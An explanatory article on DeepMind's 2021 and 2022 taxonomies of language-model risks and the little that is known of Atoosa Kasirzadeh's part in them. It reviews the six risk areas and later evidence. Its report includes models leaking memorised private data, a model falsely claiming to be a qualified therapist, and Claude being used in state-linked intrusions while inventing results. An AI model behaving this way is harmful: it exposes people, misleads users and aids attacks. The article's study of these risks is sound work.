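# Atoosa Kasirzadeh and DeepMind's Taxonomy of Risks from Language Models

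## How the report was made, and what is known of Kasirzadeh's part

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), catalogues ways that text-generating AI systems could hurt people. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, released it on 8 December 2021. Its 23 authors sorted 21 risks into six areas. In June 2022 they published a shorter, revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which publishes peer-reviewed research on the social effects of computing. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who first trained as a mathematician, is listed tenth on both papers.

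### What a language model is

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words or characters. For any sentence it yields a number: how likely that sentence is, given the patterns in the text the model learned from. Models that write text usually reach this number one step at a time, using a formula that Weidinger and colleagues set out in their appendix:

p(w) = p(w1) · p(w2|w1) ··· p(wT|w1, …, wT−1)

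Here w is a sequence of T words, w1 is the first word, and the upright bar means "given", so p(w2|w1) is the probability of the second word given the first. If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "dog" 0.01 after "the", and "barked" 0.02 after "the dog", then the probability of "the dog barked" is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 100,000. "The dog evaporated" would have a far lower probability, because "evaporated" hardly ever follows "the dog".

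The system writes by the same method. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next word, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Always choosing the most probable word often works badly, so developers add a little randomness. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) after each batch of real text to make that text more likely. This adjustment doesn't depend on whether the text is true or decent. If falsehoods or insults are common in the training text, a model that predicts well will also give them considerable probability, and several of the 21 risks arise from this.

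Frederick Jelinek's research group used the idea for speech recognition in the 1970s and 1980s, long before chatbots. The group wanted to find the sentence with the highest p(language|input), its probability given a recording. Up to a constant factor, this equals p(input|language), the probability of that sound if someone said the sentence, multiplied by p(language), the probability of anyone saying it at all. The second factor is a language model. It doesn't depend on the audio, so in principle the same model can help with translation or question answering.

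In the years before the report, language models changed mostly in design and scale. The transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, has "self-attention" layers, which use the neighbouring words to process each word. Developers then trained transformers with far more parameters on far more text, and the resulting systems could handle a much wider range of tasks than earlier ones.

### The setting in 2020 and 2021

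GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020, made this generality hard to ignore. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced it, described how the model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no retraining. The model could also be misused. Weidinger and colleagues recount in the 2022 paper that a college student made international headlines by showing that GPT-3 could write compelling fake news.

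Critics were writing at the same time. In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" at FAccT. The DeepMind authors cite it repeatedly on the environmental impact of training, on how a model can lock in the norms of the time when its training text was written, and on the unequal spread of benefits and burdens. Other surveys of the dangers came out that year, including a very long one from Stanford on "foundation models". Four of the 23 DeepMind authors (Zac Kenton, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving) had also co-written a paper on the alignment of language agents in March 2021.

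Lists of risks already existed, but Weidinger and colleagues thought the field lacked a comprehensive taxonomy that would let people evaluate models systematically. Their reason for building one came from "responsible innovation", an approach that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten had laid out in 2013. Under this approach, people who develop a technology should anticipate its effects while they are still developing it, reflect on them, bring in other perspectives and communities, and act on what they learn. A taxonomy of risks helps mainly with anticipating effects. It cannot settle whether a language model is worth building, and Weidinger and colleagues did not try to settle that. They left benefits out and called for separate work on them.

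### Dates, method and aims

The team began in autumn 2020 and, by its own account, finished in summer 2021. Somebody was evidently still adding to the text after that, because the 2021 report cites several papers from September 2021 and the December paper on Gopher, DeepMind's own large language model.

DeepMind published the risk report on the same day as the paper on Gopher, its language model with 280 billion parameters. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced both in *Language modelling at scale*, along with RETRO, a model design that looks up passages in a large store of text when generating its output. This reduces the energy needed for training and makes outputs easier to trace to their sources. They acknowledged that Gopher repeated itself, reflected stereotypes and produced confident but false statements.

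The two versions describe the method a little differently. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they had collected risks from existing sources, including work in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as civil society reports and the news. They then added others from their own experience and expertise. In the 2022 version, DeepMind researchers began with "horizon-scanning" workshops, where people from several fields try to identify both problems that have already appeared and those that have not yet. An in-depth literature review followed, to deepen the analysis and check for gaps. Weidinger and colleagues then grouped the risks by common themes, which gave the six areas.

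Neither description includes the number of workshops, who attended, or how the group decided that a candidate risk was too far-fetched to list, which makes the selection hard for an outsider to check. Responsible innovation also calls for dialogue with affected communities and the wider public, but the workshops brought together researchers at DeepMind, and every author gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The authors acknowledged this, describing the work as a collaboration "within our own research organisation" and naming outside perspectives as the next step. They also had a decent argument for starting inside: only a few groups had access to raw models, so few others could assess the models early, and the duty to do so fell largely on the developers.

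Weidinger and colleagues stated three aims. They wanted to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, by broadening and structuring the discussion of safety and ethics. They also wanted to contribute to public debate about the risks and what to do about them. Their third aim was to guide research groups working on mitigation, which is why they divided the subject into problems small enough to work on individually.

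They also limited the report to the harms of operating language models, so it leaves out the working conditions of data annotators and the supply chains for hardware, and mentions the environmental cost of training only briefly. It also excludes systems that combine language with vision or robotics, superintelligence, and any risk that seemed to depend on capabilities several years away. The last exclusion is now the most dated, though they described the 2021 report as a snapshot that would need updating.

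### Kasirzadeh's career

Kasirzadeh worked in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, before moving into AI ethics. She studied engineering and mathematics in Iran, Sweden and Switzerland, and in 2015 earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique de Montréal, where she worked on models and algorithms for large-scale decisions. In an interview for Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, she recalls using Air Canada's data to design personalised schedules for pilots and co-pilots. Through that work and stints at AI companies and in consulting, she saw how much computational systems influence the organisations around them. She grew more interested in the values people embed in such tools than in the tools themselves, and in 2021 earned a second doctorate, in philosophy of science and technology, at the University of Toronto.

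While finishing it she held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Australian National University, on the Humanizing Machine Intelligence project. Her biography there, Australian National University's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, dates from around spring 2021. In it she says she has accepted a tenure-track post at the University of Edinburgh and will spend "Summer — Fall 2021" as a visiting research scientist at DeepMind, working on the ethics of AI. Her later staff profile, University of Edinburgh's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, confirms that the visit took place.

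The project was already running in autumn 2020, well before Kasirzadeh's visit. If she joined it when she arrived, colleagues had already been working on the draft for most of a year, and she would have contributed to the last stretch of writing and the revisions of autumn 2021. The dates alone don't rule out that she helped earlier, from Toronto or Canberra.

At Edinburgh, Kasirzadeh was also a research lead at the Centre for Technomoral Futures. She then became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with affiliations in philosophy and in software and societal systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* also lists her as former visiting faculty at Google Research, a research group leader at the Alan Turing Institute, and a member of the steering committee of FAccT, the conference that published the 2022 paper.

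Kasirzadeh appears to have held posts at Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind at the same time, though a trade site reported in 2026 that she was moving from Carnegie Mellon to DeepMind. On her undated PhilPeople profile, *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, she writes that she is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and "also a Research Scientist at Google DeepMind". Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that made her an AI2050 early career fellow in 2023, describes the DeepMind job as part-time in its directory, *Fellows Community*. That entry mentions an appointment for 2025 to 2027, so it is fairly recent. Neither page shows whether she has since moved to DeepMind entirely.

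### The evidence on her contribution

Kasirzadeh is listed tenth of 23 authors in both versions, each time with DeepMind and the University of Toronto as her affiliations. Almost nothing else is known about her part in the work.

The 2021 report has no paragraph, in its acknowledgements or its appendix, on who had the idea, who ran the study and who wrote which part, though some scientific papers include one. The acknowledgements thank seven people for comments on drafts, and the conclusion calls the work "deeply collaborative", citing the author list as proof. The main text and acknowledgements of the 2022 paper don't break down roles either. Weidinger is that paper's corresponding author, the contact for readers, and she also co-signed DeepMind's announcement, so her leading role is clearer than anyone else's.

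Author order is at best a weak hint of what Kasirzadeh contributed. Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work first and senior researchers last, while a place in the middle of a long list can mean almost anything. Between versions, Jonathan Uesato rose from fifth to second and John Mellor went from second to sixth, which suggests that someone reconsidered the ranking for the revision. Kasirzadeh stayed tenth, which is compatible with having written a few substantial passages, commented steadily on everyone else's, or taken part in the workshops.

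One passage in the report does cite Kasirzadeh's own research. In discussing how to reduce the risks, Weidinger and colleagues write that defining a good explanation of an AI system's output is still an open challenge. They cite her "Reasons, Values, Stakeholders", a philosophical framework for explainable AI that she had presented at FAccT in March 2021, along with a work by Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller. The passage goes on to argue that a victim of discrimination by an opaque model cannot get the reasons needed to seek redress. Kasirzadeh may have written this passage, but the citation alone doesn't establish it.

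The citation doesn't show that Kasirzadeh wrote those paragraphs. It shows that somebody on the team knew her paper and found it relevant, and any of the other 22 could have known a colleague's paper. The same sentence also cites Coyle and Weller, who wrote no part of the report. Kasirzadeh wasn't the only philosopher on the team either, since Gabriel is one too. She may well have drafted the paragraphs, suggested the reference, or asked for the topic to be included. The citation fits all of these equally well, and it also fits her having had nothing to do with the paragraphs.

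Those involved have not described Kasirzadeh's part in the places where a reader would most expect it. Rae and colleagues write of "our paper" throughout the announcement and single out no contributor. In the Carnegie Mellon interview, Kasirzadeh discusses her work on AI risk at some length without mentioning the taxonomy, and her profiles at Edinburgh and on PhilPeople mention DeepMind only as an employer.

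The PhilSci-Archive, an online repository for philosophy of science, wrongly lists Kasirzadeh as the sole author of the FAccT paper, under the title *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022). She deposited the file on 8 December 2022. The venue, page numbers and abstract match those of the 23-author paper, so this is the same work. Most likely, the co-authors were left off the deposit form, which the depositor has to fill in. The record also offers ready-made citations for export, so the mistake can spread to other bibliographies. The University of Edinburgh's repository lists all the authors, with Weidinger first and Kasirzadeh tenth.

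## The six risk areas and twenty-one risks of the 2021 report

Weidinger and colleagues grouped their 21 risks by how the harm comes about. They labelled eleven risks "observed" because they considered them well documented, and ten "anticipated" because their likelihood needed further analysis.

| Risk area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust, toxic or oppressive tendencies in its training text | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
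| II. Information hazards | The model produces private or safety-critical facts that its training data contain or imply | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring other sensitive information |
| III. Misinformation harms | The model assigns high probability to false, misleading or poor-quality information | Spreading false or misleading information; causing material harm through bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
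| IV. Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | An application engages its users in conversation | Harmful stereotypes through an implied gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance or unsafe use by people who treat the system as human-like; exploitation of users' trust, nudging and manipulation |
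| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups far more than others | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" are only approximate. Stereotyping through an assistant's implied gender counts as observed because of studies of voice assistants, most of which did not run on language models at the time. Disinformation counts as anticipated, although a student's fake blog post written with GPT-3 had already reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum.

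The report illustrates each risk in the first five areas with a short, usually invented exchange between a user and a model. It gives none for the sixth area, because a single answer can't show a lost job or a higher energy bill.

### Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity

A model can score well on its developers' measure by closely matching prejudiced text, even though the result is bad by any social measure. Weidinger and colleagues described two main ways that prejudice enters the text. Writing from an unequal society reflects that inequality, and some communities contribute far less of the writing than others. A model can also exaggerate a small bias in its data, which researchers call bias amplification.

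The harm can be allocational or representational. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example when CV-screening software recommends fewer women. It causes representational harm when it stereotypes, misrepresents or demeans a group, even if no one loses a job or a loan as a result.

The report's example of stereotyping is real output from GPT-3. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave the model the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained words from a list of violent terms. When they had it complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", it produced "terrorist" or a close relative in 23% of runs, while "Jewish" led to "money" in 5%. The report quotes these figures as shares of "test cases", which sounds like a broad survey,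 but each comes from running one prompt 100 times. The difference between religions is still hard to dismiss. With the six most effective positive adjectives in the prompt, violent continuations about Muslims fell to 20%, which was still above the 13–15% for Christians.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found few violent completions in InstructGPT, a later OpenAI model fine-tuned against biased and toxic output. When they replaced the religious labels with common names associated with each religion, the rate rose several-fold. The bias was many times stronger in the still later ChatGPT with either kind of prompt.

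Recent evidence on hiring looks quite different. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3 points, and four had no clear gap. The comparison between generations is limited because it includes only one older model. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A candidate's place in the list had about as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured.

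Names on a CV are a narrow test, though, and stereotyped associations persist in many models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, designed a task in which models pair words such as "career" and "family" with, for example, men's or women's names. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used it to test 15 stereotypes, scoring answers from −1 to 1, where 0 is unbiased and 1 is fully stereotypical. The average was 0.49. When the models reasoned before answering, scores fell from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI's models, but hardly changed for Gemini and Llama. So the mechanism described in the 2021 report still operates, and later training seems to have changed how models treat job applications more than it has changed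 the associations they learned.

Exclusionary norms are a less obvious problem. In the report's invented exchange, the model is asked what a family is and describes a man and a woman who marry and have children, which leaves out single parents and same-sex couples, among others. Weidinger and colleagues suggest this may happen because the model always chooses the most probable next word, and so always gives the most common view. Developers often add some randomness to that choice, so this can't be the whole cause. Weidinger and colleagues also worry that old norms may become more entrenched over time, because people who read a model's output may repeat those norms in text that is used to train the next model.

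Toxic language includes insults, threats and hate speech, though there is no generally agreed definition. Toxicity detectors wrongly flag text from marginalised groups more often than other text, especially text in African American English, and methods for removing toxicity from a model's output also work less well for these groups. Part of the difficulty is that whether a word is toxic depends on context. "Queer" was long used as a slur, but many people now use it to describe themselves, so a filter that matches only the word will block some of them.

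The remaining risk in this area is lower performance for some languages and social groups. In the invented exchange, a user asks in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals, and the model can't answer. It answers the same question fully and correctly in English. One reason for such gaps is a lack of text, and another is a lack of money. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, but nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training datasets for it. Developers may also fail to notice the gap, because users who get poor answers in their own language or dialect often switch to one that works better.

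### Information hazards

An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that comes from spreading true information, even if nobody makes a mistake or means any harm. For example, a model could cause distress by correctly telling someone of a grave diagnosis when no doctor is there to help.

The observed risk here is leaking private information. In the invented exchange, a user asks for the address and phone number of a named Facebook employee and gets them. A real chatbot, Lee Luda from the South Korean company ScatterLab, had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

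Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed how such leaks happen. They generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and picked out passages that it rated far more probable than a comparison model did, since such a gap suggests memorisation. Of the 1,800 candidates selected this way, more than 600 were verbatim training text, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of these passages had appeared in only one document. For GPT-2's output as a whole, Weidinger and colleagues cite the same researchers' estimate that at least 0.1% of samples were verbatim copies. Ordinary users can also encounter memorised text. Carlini and colleagues found one such passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3.

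Some developers have since reduced this kind of copying. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's researchers gave their models the openings of passages from the training data and checked whether the models continued them word for word. The Gemma 3 models reproduced passages much less often than earlier models, and an automated detector found no personal information in the memorised text. Overlap with existing text is still common. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to 15% of chat models' output, under ordinary prompts, matched text from the web. This doesn't show a rise from the 0.1% figure, which counts whole samples rather than a share of the text. Text that matches a public web page also doesn't necessarily expose private information.

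A model can also correctly infer private information it has never seen, such as a person's religion, income or sexual orientation, from patterns in what other people write. In the invented exchange, a user who may be planning blackmail asks about a politician's personal life, and the model infers the politician's habits from preferences and social media posts. Wrong inferences can also hurt people if an employer or a surveillance agency acts on them.

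The victim may not be able to tell whether a model leaked a private fact or inferred it, but the remedies differ. To prevent leaks, developers can remove private data before training or use differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single record can affect the model. Neither does much to prevent inference, because the inferred fact was never in the data, and deleting one person's records leaves the patterns in everyone else's. To prevent inference, developers have to stop an application from drawing certain conclusions.

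The third risk extends both problems to other sensitive information, such as trade secrets, military plans and security flaws. Weidinger and colleagues thought future models might piece such secrets together from scattered documents. They were wary of strict filters, which could amount to censorship, because disclosure can also protect people.

### Misinformation harms

Training does not account for whether a sentence is true, so a model also learns from the false sentences in its training text. Many of these are lines from novels, jokes and fairy tales rather than lies or mistakes.

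Removing false statements from the training text would not solve the problem. Suppose a model learns only from true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It can learn the pattern that a person owns a thing, and may then give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which isn't in the training text and may be false. If it learned only that the two names are interchangeable and so are the two possessions, it would give each of the four possible sentences a probability of one quarter. The model is useful because it can form sentences that aren't in its training text, but that ability also causes the error here.

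Truth also depends on things outside the text. The sentence "Obama is president" was true in 2010 and false in 2020. Weidinger and colleagues concluded from all this that larger models alone would not fully solve the problem. Their argument supports that conclusion, but we can't infer from it how many errors will remain. A model could be wrong once in a million answers and still be consistent with everything they wrote. A system can also get some of the missing context by, for instance, looking up the date or searching a collection of documents, as DeepMind's RETRO did.

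The misinformation area has three risks, all labelled observed. False or misleading information can deceive individual users and, at scale, erode trust in shared sources of knowledge. In an invented exchange, the model correctly answers that people drive on the left in India but wrongly answers that they drive on the right in Britain. Bad information can also cause material harm, as when a user describes a sudden headache, nausea and double vision, possible signs of an aneurysm, and the model suggests a hangover. A model can also lead users to unethical or illegal acts, as when it invents a study that recommends "physical escalation" to a quarrelling couple. The evidence for this last risk was thin. GPT-3 had done little better than chance at matching virtues to descriptions of behaviour, which shows that the model had poor ethical judgement but not that any user had acted on it.

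The most interesting claim in this area concerns accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time, they write, may "arguably" be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will come to rely on it heavily and its rare mistakes will then have worse consequences. They offer no data for this, but a rough calculation shows what it would take:

harm = error rate × reliance × severity

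Reliance here means the number of answers people act on without checking, and severity means the average damage when such an answer is wrong. The accurate model is wrong 1% of the time and the other model 50%, so the accurate model does more harm only if its reliance multiplied by its severity is more than 50 times the other model's.

The claim that a more accurate model can do more harm is hard to believe for a single user with a fixed set of questions. Suppose the user asks each model 1,000 questions, the accurate model is wrong 1% of the time and the poor one 50% of the time, and all mistakes do equal damage. If the user trusts the accurate model completely, they act on 10 wrong answers. The poor model would do less harm only if they acted on fewer than 20 of its answers. The claim is easier to believe across a whole society, because a good model attracts far more use. If people act on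 100,000 answers from the accurate model and only 1,000 from the poor one, they act on 1,000 mistakes from the accurate model and 500 from the poor one. The accurate model's mistakes could also be more severe, since nobody would trust the poor model with a drug dosage.

The claim can be true of total harm, but it is a weak reason to prefer a less accurate model. The accurate model in this example also gave 99,000 correct answers, and many of the people who got them would otherwise have asked somebody less reliable. The argument does support watching how people use a model as it improves. Models have become much more accurate since 2021, which gives users more reason to stop checking.

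### Malicious uses

In this area, the model may do exactly what its user wants. Weidinger and colleagues labelled all four risks as "anticipated", and in each of their invented exchanges the model complies with a harmful request.

Disinformation was the risk with the most evidence, but specialists disagreed about whether models would make it cheaper, and some expected hired writers to remain better value. The DeepMind authors worried most about false majorities, in which automated text makes a fringe opinion look widespread. Simpler bots had already flooded an American public consultation on internet regulation in 2017.

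They expected language models to make fraud, scams and targeted manipulation more effective. Mass email already costs almost nothing, but a model could make messages more personal and convincing, or imitate someone the victim knows. They also listed help with code for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use. This was a forecast about better coding assistants, since those of 2021 still needed a good deal of human correction.

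A language model that can sort text can be used for illegitimate surveillance and censorship as well as for good purposes. Social networks were already using language models to find hate speech. In the invented exchange, the user asks the model to flag any writing that criticises the government. This is nearly the same technical task, but it is harmful because of who is asking and what they will do with the result.

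### Human-computer interaction harms

These risks arise with conversational agents, meaning chatbots and assistants that talk with people. People mostly use language with other people, so they may treat a fluent machine as a person. In research that Weidinger and colleagues cite, users responded more socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew they were talking to machines.

One consequence is overreliance or unsafe use. In the invented exchange, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the model claims to be a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. A user who believes this may trust the model with problems it can't handle. People may also blame the model for its errors, which takes attention away from the company that built it.

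A second consequence is that an agent can exploit users' trust to obtain private information, or to nudge and manipulate them. In the report's invented example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the model replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. This mild question could draw out information that a recipe site would not get. In one experiment, people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one, though there was little research with highly capable agents in 2021.

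The last risk is that an agent promotes stereotypes by implying a gender or ethnic identity. It is the only risk in this area labelled "observed". For example, an assistant called Jannine tells a user called Jack that his wish is her command. Researchers in South Korea had examined five voice assistants and found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. The first risk area also covers stereotypes, but those come from the training text, whereas a designer chooses an assistant's name and voice.

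### Automation, access and environmental harms

The shared mechanism fits this area less well than the other five. Uneven distribution of benefits explains three of the four risks fairly well, but not the environmental one, because a data centre uses the same electricity and cooling water whoever benefits from it.

The environmental impact of running models had received less attention than that of training them, but Weidinger and colleagues thought it might well be larger. Amazon's cloud division had attributed 90% of its machine learning demand to running finished models, and Nvidia had given a figure of 80–90%. These figures covered machine learning in general, so they were only a rough guide to language models. Greater efficiency would not necessarily reduce the total impact, because cheaper training may lead developers to train larger models.

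*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* considers mass unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term and is more concerned with inequality and job quality. Automation might create a few well-paid research jobs and many poorly paid ones checking a model's output, with a faster pace and less autonomy. The risk to creative economies is that a model could write something close enough to a novelist's work to replace it but different enough to avoid infringing copyright, leaving the novelist with less income and no legal claim. The report also notes a possible benefit, that cheap substitutes could bring educational and creative material to more people.

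The remaining risk is unequal access to benefits. Using a model requires an internet connection, suitable hardware and some skill. Developers also find it easier to build products for groups whose language the model handles well, so people for whom it already works badly may also get fewer good products.

### Where the risks originate

Weidinger and colleagues sorted the risks by mechanism and also identified six points of origin in building or using a model. The choice of training data leads to discrimination and information hazards. Leaks also occur because a model isn't robust enough against revealing what it has memorised. Misinformation comes from the model's structure and training process, and environmental harm from the amount of computation. Malicious uses come from the intentions of users and developers, and much of the inequality comes from differences in who can build and afford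 applications. The list leaves out conversational harms, which Weidinger and colleagues trace elsewhere to training objectives and product design.

Knowing where risks originate helps because one remedy may address several of them. Careful selection of training text, for instance, could reduce stereotypes, toxic language and leaks of private data. But the report warns that the origin is only a partial guide, and that a remedy further downstream is sometimes easier. Private data should not be in the training text, but finding all of it in a huge scrape of the web may be impractical, so developers can also add protection during training and restrict who may use the model and for what. Misinformation is even harder to fix at its source because it arises from the way models learn, and the report looks to policymakers and civil society as well as developers to address it.

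Addressing a risk at its origin can also make another risk worse. If developers clean the training text with a toxicity filter that is biased against some groups, they will remove harmless writing by those groups, and the model will learn less about how those groups speak.

Sometimes a risk has no good remedy at its origin. Amazon once built a model to rank job applicants by their CVs, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected that, but the model still disadvantaged women because it had learned from the company's past hiring. Amazon didn't have enough data on successful female applicants to retrain it, and eventually dropped the project.

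## The 2022 paper, and what became of the risks it anticipated

The 2021 report put much of its advice on mitigation in a discussion near the end. In the FAccT paper of June 2022, Weidinger and colleagues moved that advice next to the risks it addresses, so each observed risk has one paragraph of evidence and another on mitigation. They cut the invented exchanges with a model and the separate section on where risks originate.

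The anticipated risks got much less space, with no mitigation paragraphs of their own and only some general suggestions for each risk area. This is understandable in a short conference paper, but it gave developers less help with these risks, which they had more time to prevent.

### What changed between the versions

Weidinger and colleagues still wrote of 21 risks, in both the abstract and the introduction, but the paper has only 20 risk headings.

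| Risk area, as named in 2022 | 2021: observed / anticipated | 2022: observed / anticipated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | New name (formerly "Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity") |
| II. Information hazards | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Private and other sensitive information treated together |
| III. Misinformation harms | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | Advice that leads to unethical acts folded into material harm |
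| IV. Malicious uses | 0 / 4 | 1 / 3 | Disinformation now observed |
| V. Human-computer interaction harms | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 | Manipulation split from the exploitation of trust |
| VI. Environmental and socioeconomic harms | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | New name (formerly "Automation, access and environmental harms"); unequal access now anticipated |
| Total | 11 / 10 | 10 / 10 | |

Two mergers and one split take 21 to 20. Most likely, nobody updated the figure.

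The meaning of "observed" also narrowed. In 2021 it meant a well-documented problem, and in 2022 it meant a risk that language models themselves had already shown. This may be why unequal access moved to "anticipated", since the argument for it rested largely on how earlier technologies had spread. Disinformation moved to "observed", although much of the evidence was the same as before, including the student's fake blog post from 2020, so that move seems to reflect a change in judgement more than new facts.

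The 2022 paper doesn't apply its new definition consistently. It keeps the label "observed" for stereotyping through an assistant's implied gender, though its evidence still comes mainly from voice assistants. Its summary table also lists evidence "in large-scale LMs" for the exploitation of users and for unequal benefits, two risks that the text labels "anticipated".

Some claims became more cautious or disappeared. The 2022 paper drops the suggestion that a model that is right 99% of the time might be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time. It replaces this with the milder point that good answers on some tasks may lead users to believe bad answers on others. The heading on malicious code no longer mentions weapons.

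The revision also removed the citation of Kasirzadeh's 2021 paper on explanation. Her name appears in the list of 208 references only as a co-author of the 2021 report. The cut looks like ordinary shortening, because the passage that had cited her was reduced to a few remarks on opaque models, and the citation of Coyle and Weller in the same sentence was also removed.

### Remedies that work against each other

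Weidinger and colleagues argued that developers should plan remedies for different risks together, because fixing one risk can worsen another. Their main example was again the toxicity filter that removes harmless writing in minority dialects. Five of these researchers had co-written "Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models", one of the 2021 studies behind this warning.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of the training text is in a minority dialect, and a toxicity filter wrongly removes 20% of that text but only 5% of the rest. The dialect's share shrinks to about 0.84%, and the model has a fifth less of it to learn from. Average toxicity might still fall, so a developer who checked only that number would think the filter had worked.

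Privacy can conflict with other aims too. Researchers may need more data about members of a minority to find out whether a model treats them unfairly, and those members then lose some privacy. A company may need to know what a user intends before it can tell a disinformation campaign from a short story, and finding out can mean monitoring private conversations.

Blocking a sensitive topic can also remove useful knowledge. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues imagined a system that gives a blank response to "the Holocaust was" but completes "the Cultural Revolution was". Such a filter would reduce hate speech about the Holocaust but also make it harder to learn about.

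Some remedies help with several risks. Weidinger and colleagues recommended models that look up text, such as RETRO, for three of the six risk areas. But they did not explain how to choose when reducing one risk unavoidably makes another worse, for example how much worse a model may work for a minority in exchange for less abuse overall.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Measuring a risk doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 answers may be fine for film recommendations but unacceptable for drug doses. Weidinger and colleagues therefore argued that evaluation needs thresholds, which should be stricter where more is at stake. A language model may not be suitable for some very high-stakes uses if nobody can give strong enough assurances about it.

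The harder question is who may set the threshold. The 2021 version discussed this under the heading "fair enough". It called for a broad range of people to take part, but acknowledged that they would disagree, for instance about what counts as toxic speech. Somebody would then have to decide between them, choose whose views count for a given product, and decide how often to revisit the answer. The 2022 version changed the heading to "safe enough" and reduced most of this discussion to a clause about who gets to set the thresholds.

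Weidinger and colleagues were firmer about who should do the work, placing much of the responsibility on the organisations that develop models. They reasoned that few outsiders had access to raw models or the skill and computing power to train them, and that research turned into products quickly, often within the same company, which left others little time to react. In 2022 they added that some problems, such as those from training data, may be easier to fix early.

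These are good reasons to expect developers to test their models and fix what they find, but weaker reasons to let them decide what counts as safe enough, because a company that wants to release a product benefits from a lenient threshold. The argument from access is also weaker for open-weight models, many of which outsiders can now run themselves, than for the strongest unreleased models, which outsiders still depend on companies to access.

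### Help with malicious code

Weidinger and colleagues expected that more of the risks they anticipated would be observed over time. They gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score these expectations as precise forecasts, but later evidence can show whether the harms appeared.

The forecast that better coding assistants would help people write malware was fairly specific. In 2021 the authors cited a warning from the developers of the model behind Copilot, a coding assistant, that such tools might make it cheaper to produce polymorphic malware, which changes its features to avoid detection. They also described an experiment in which GPT-2 wrote false reports of cyber threats that expert analysts believed, and such reports could draw attention away from real attacks.

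AI companies have since reported that their own products were used for malicious coding. In November 2025 Google described experimental malware that used its Gemini model to rewrite its own code and evade detection, which is very close to the forecast. The same month, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in a series of intrusions. That goes well beyond the help with code that Weidinger and colleagues anticipated. The attackers still had to check Claude's output, because it sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work.

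This risk now clearly counts as observed. How much harm models add is still disputed, since skilled attackers could do a good deal of harm without them. The companies' reports are a poor guide to this because a company sees misuse on its own service but not what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and it chooses which cases to publish.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

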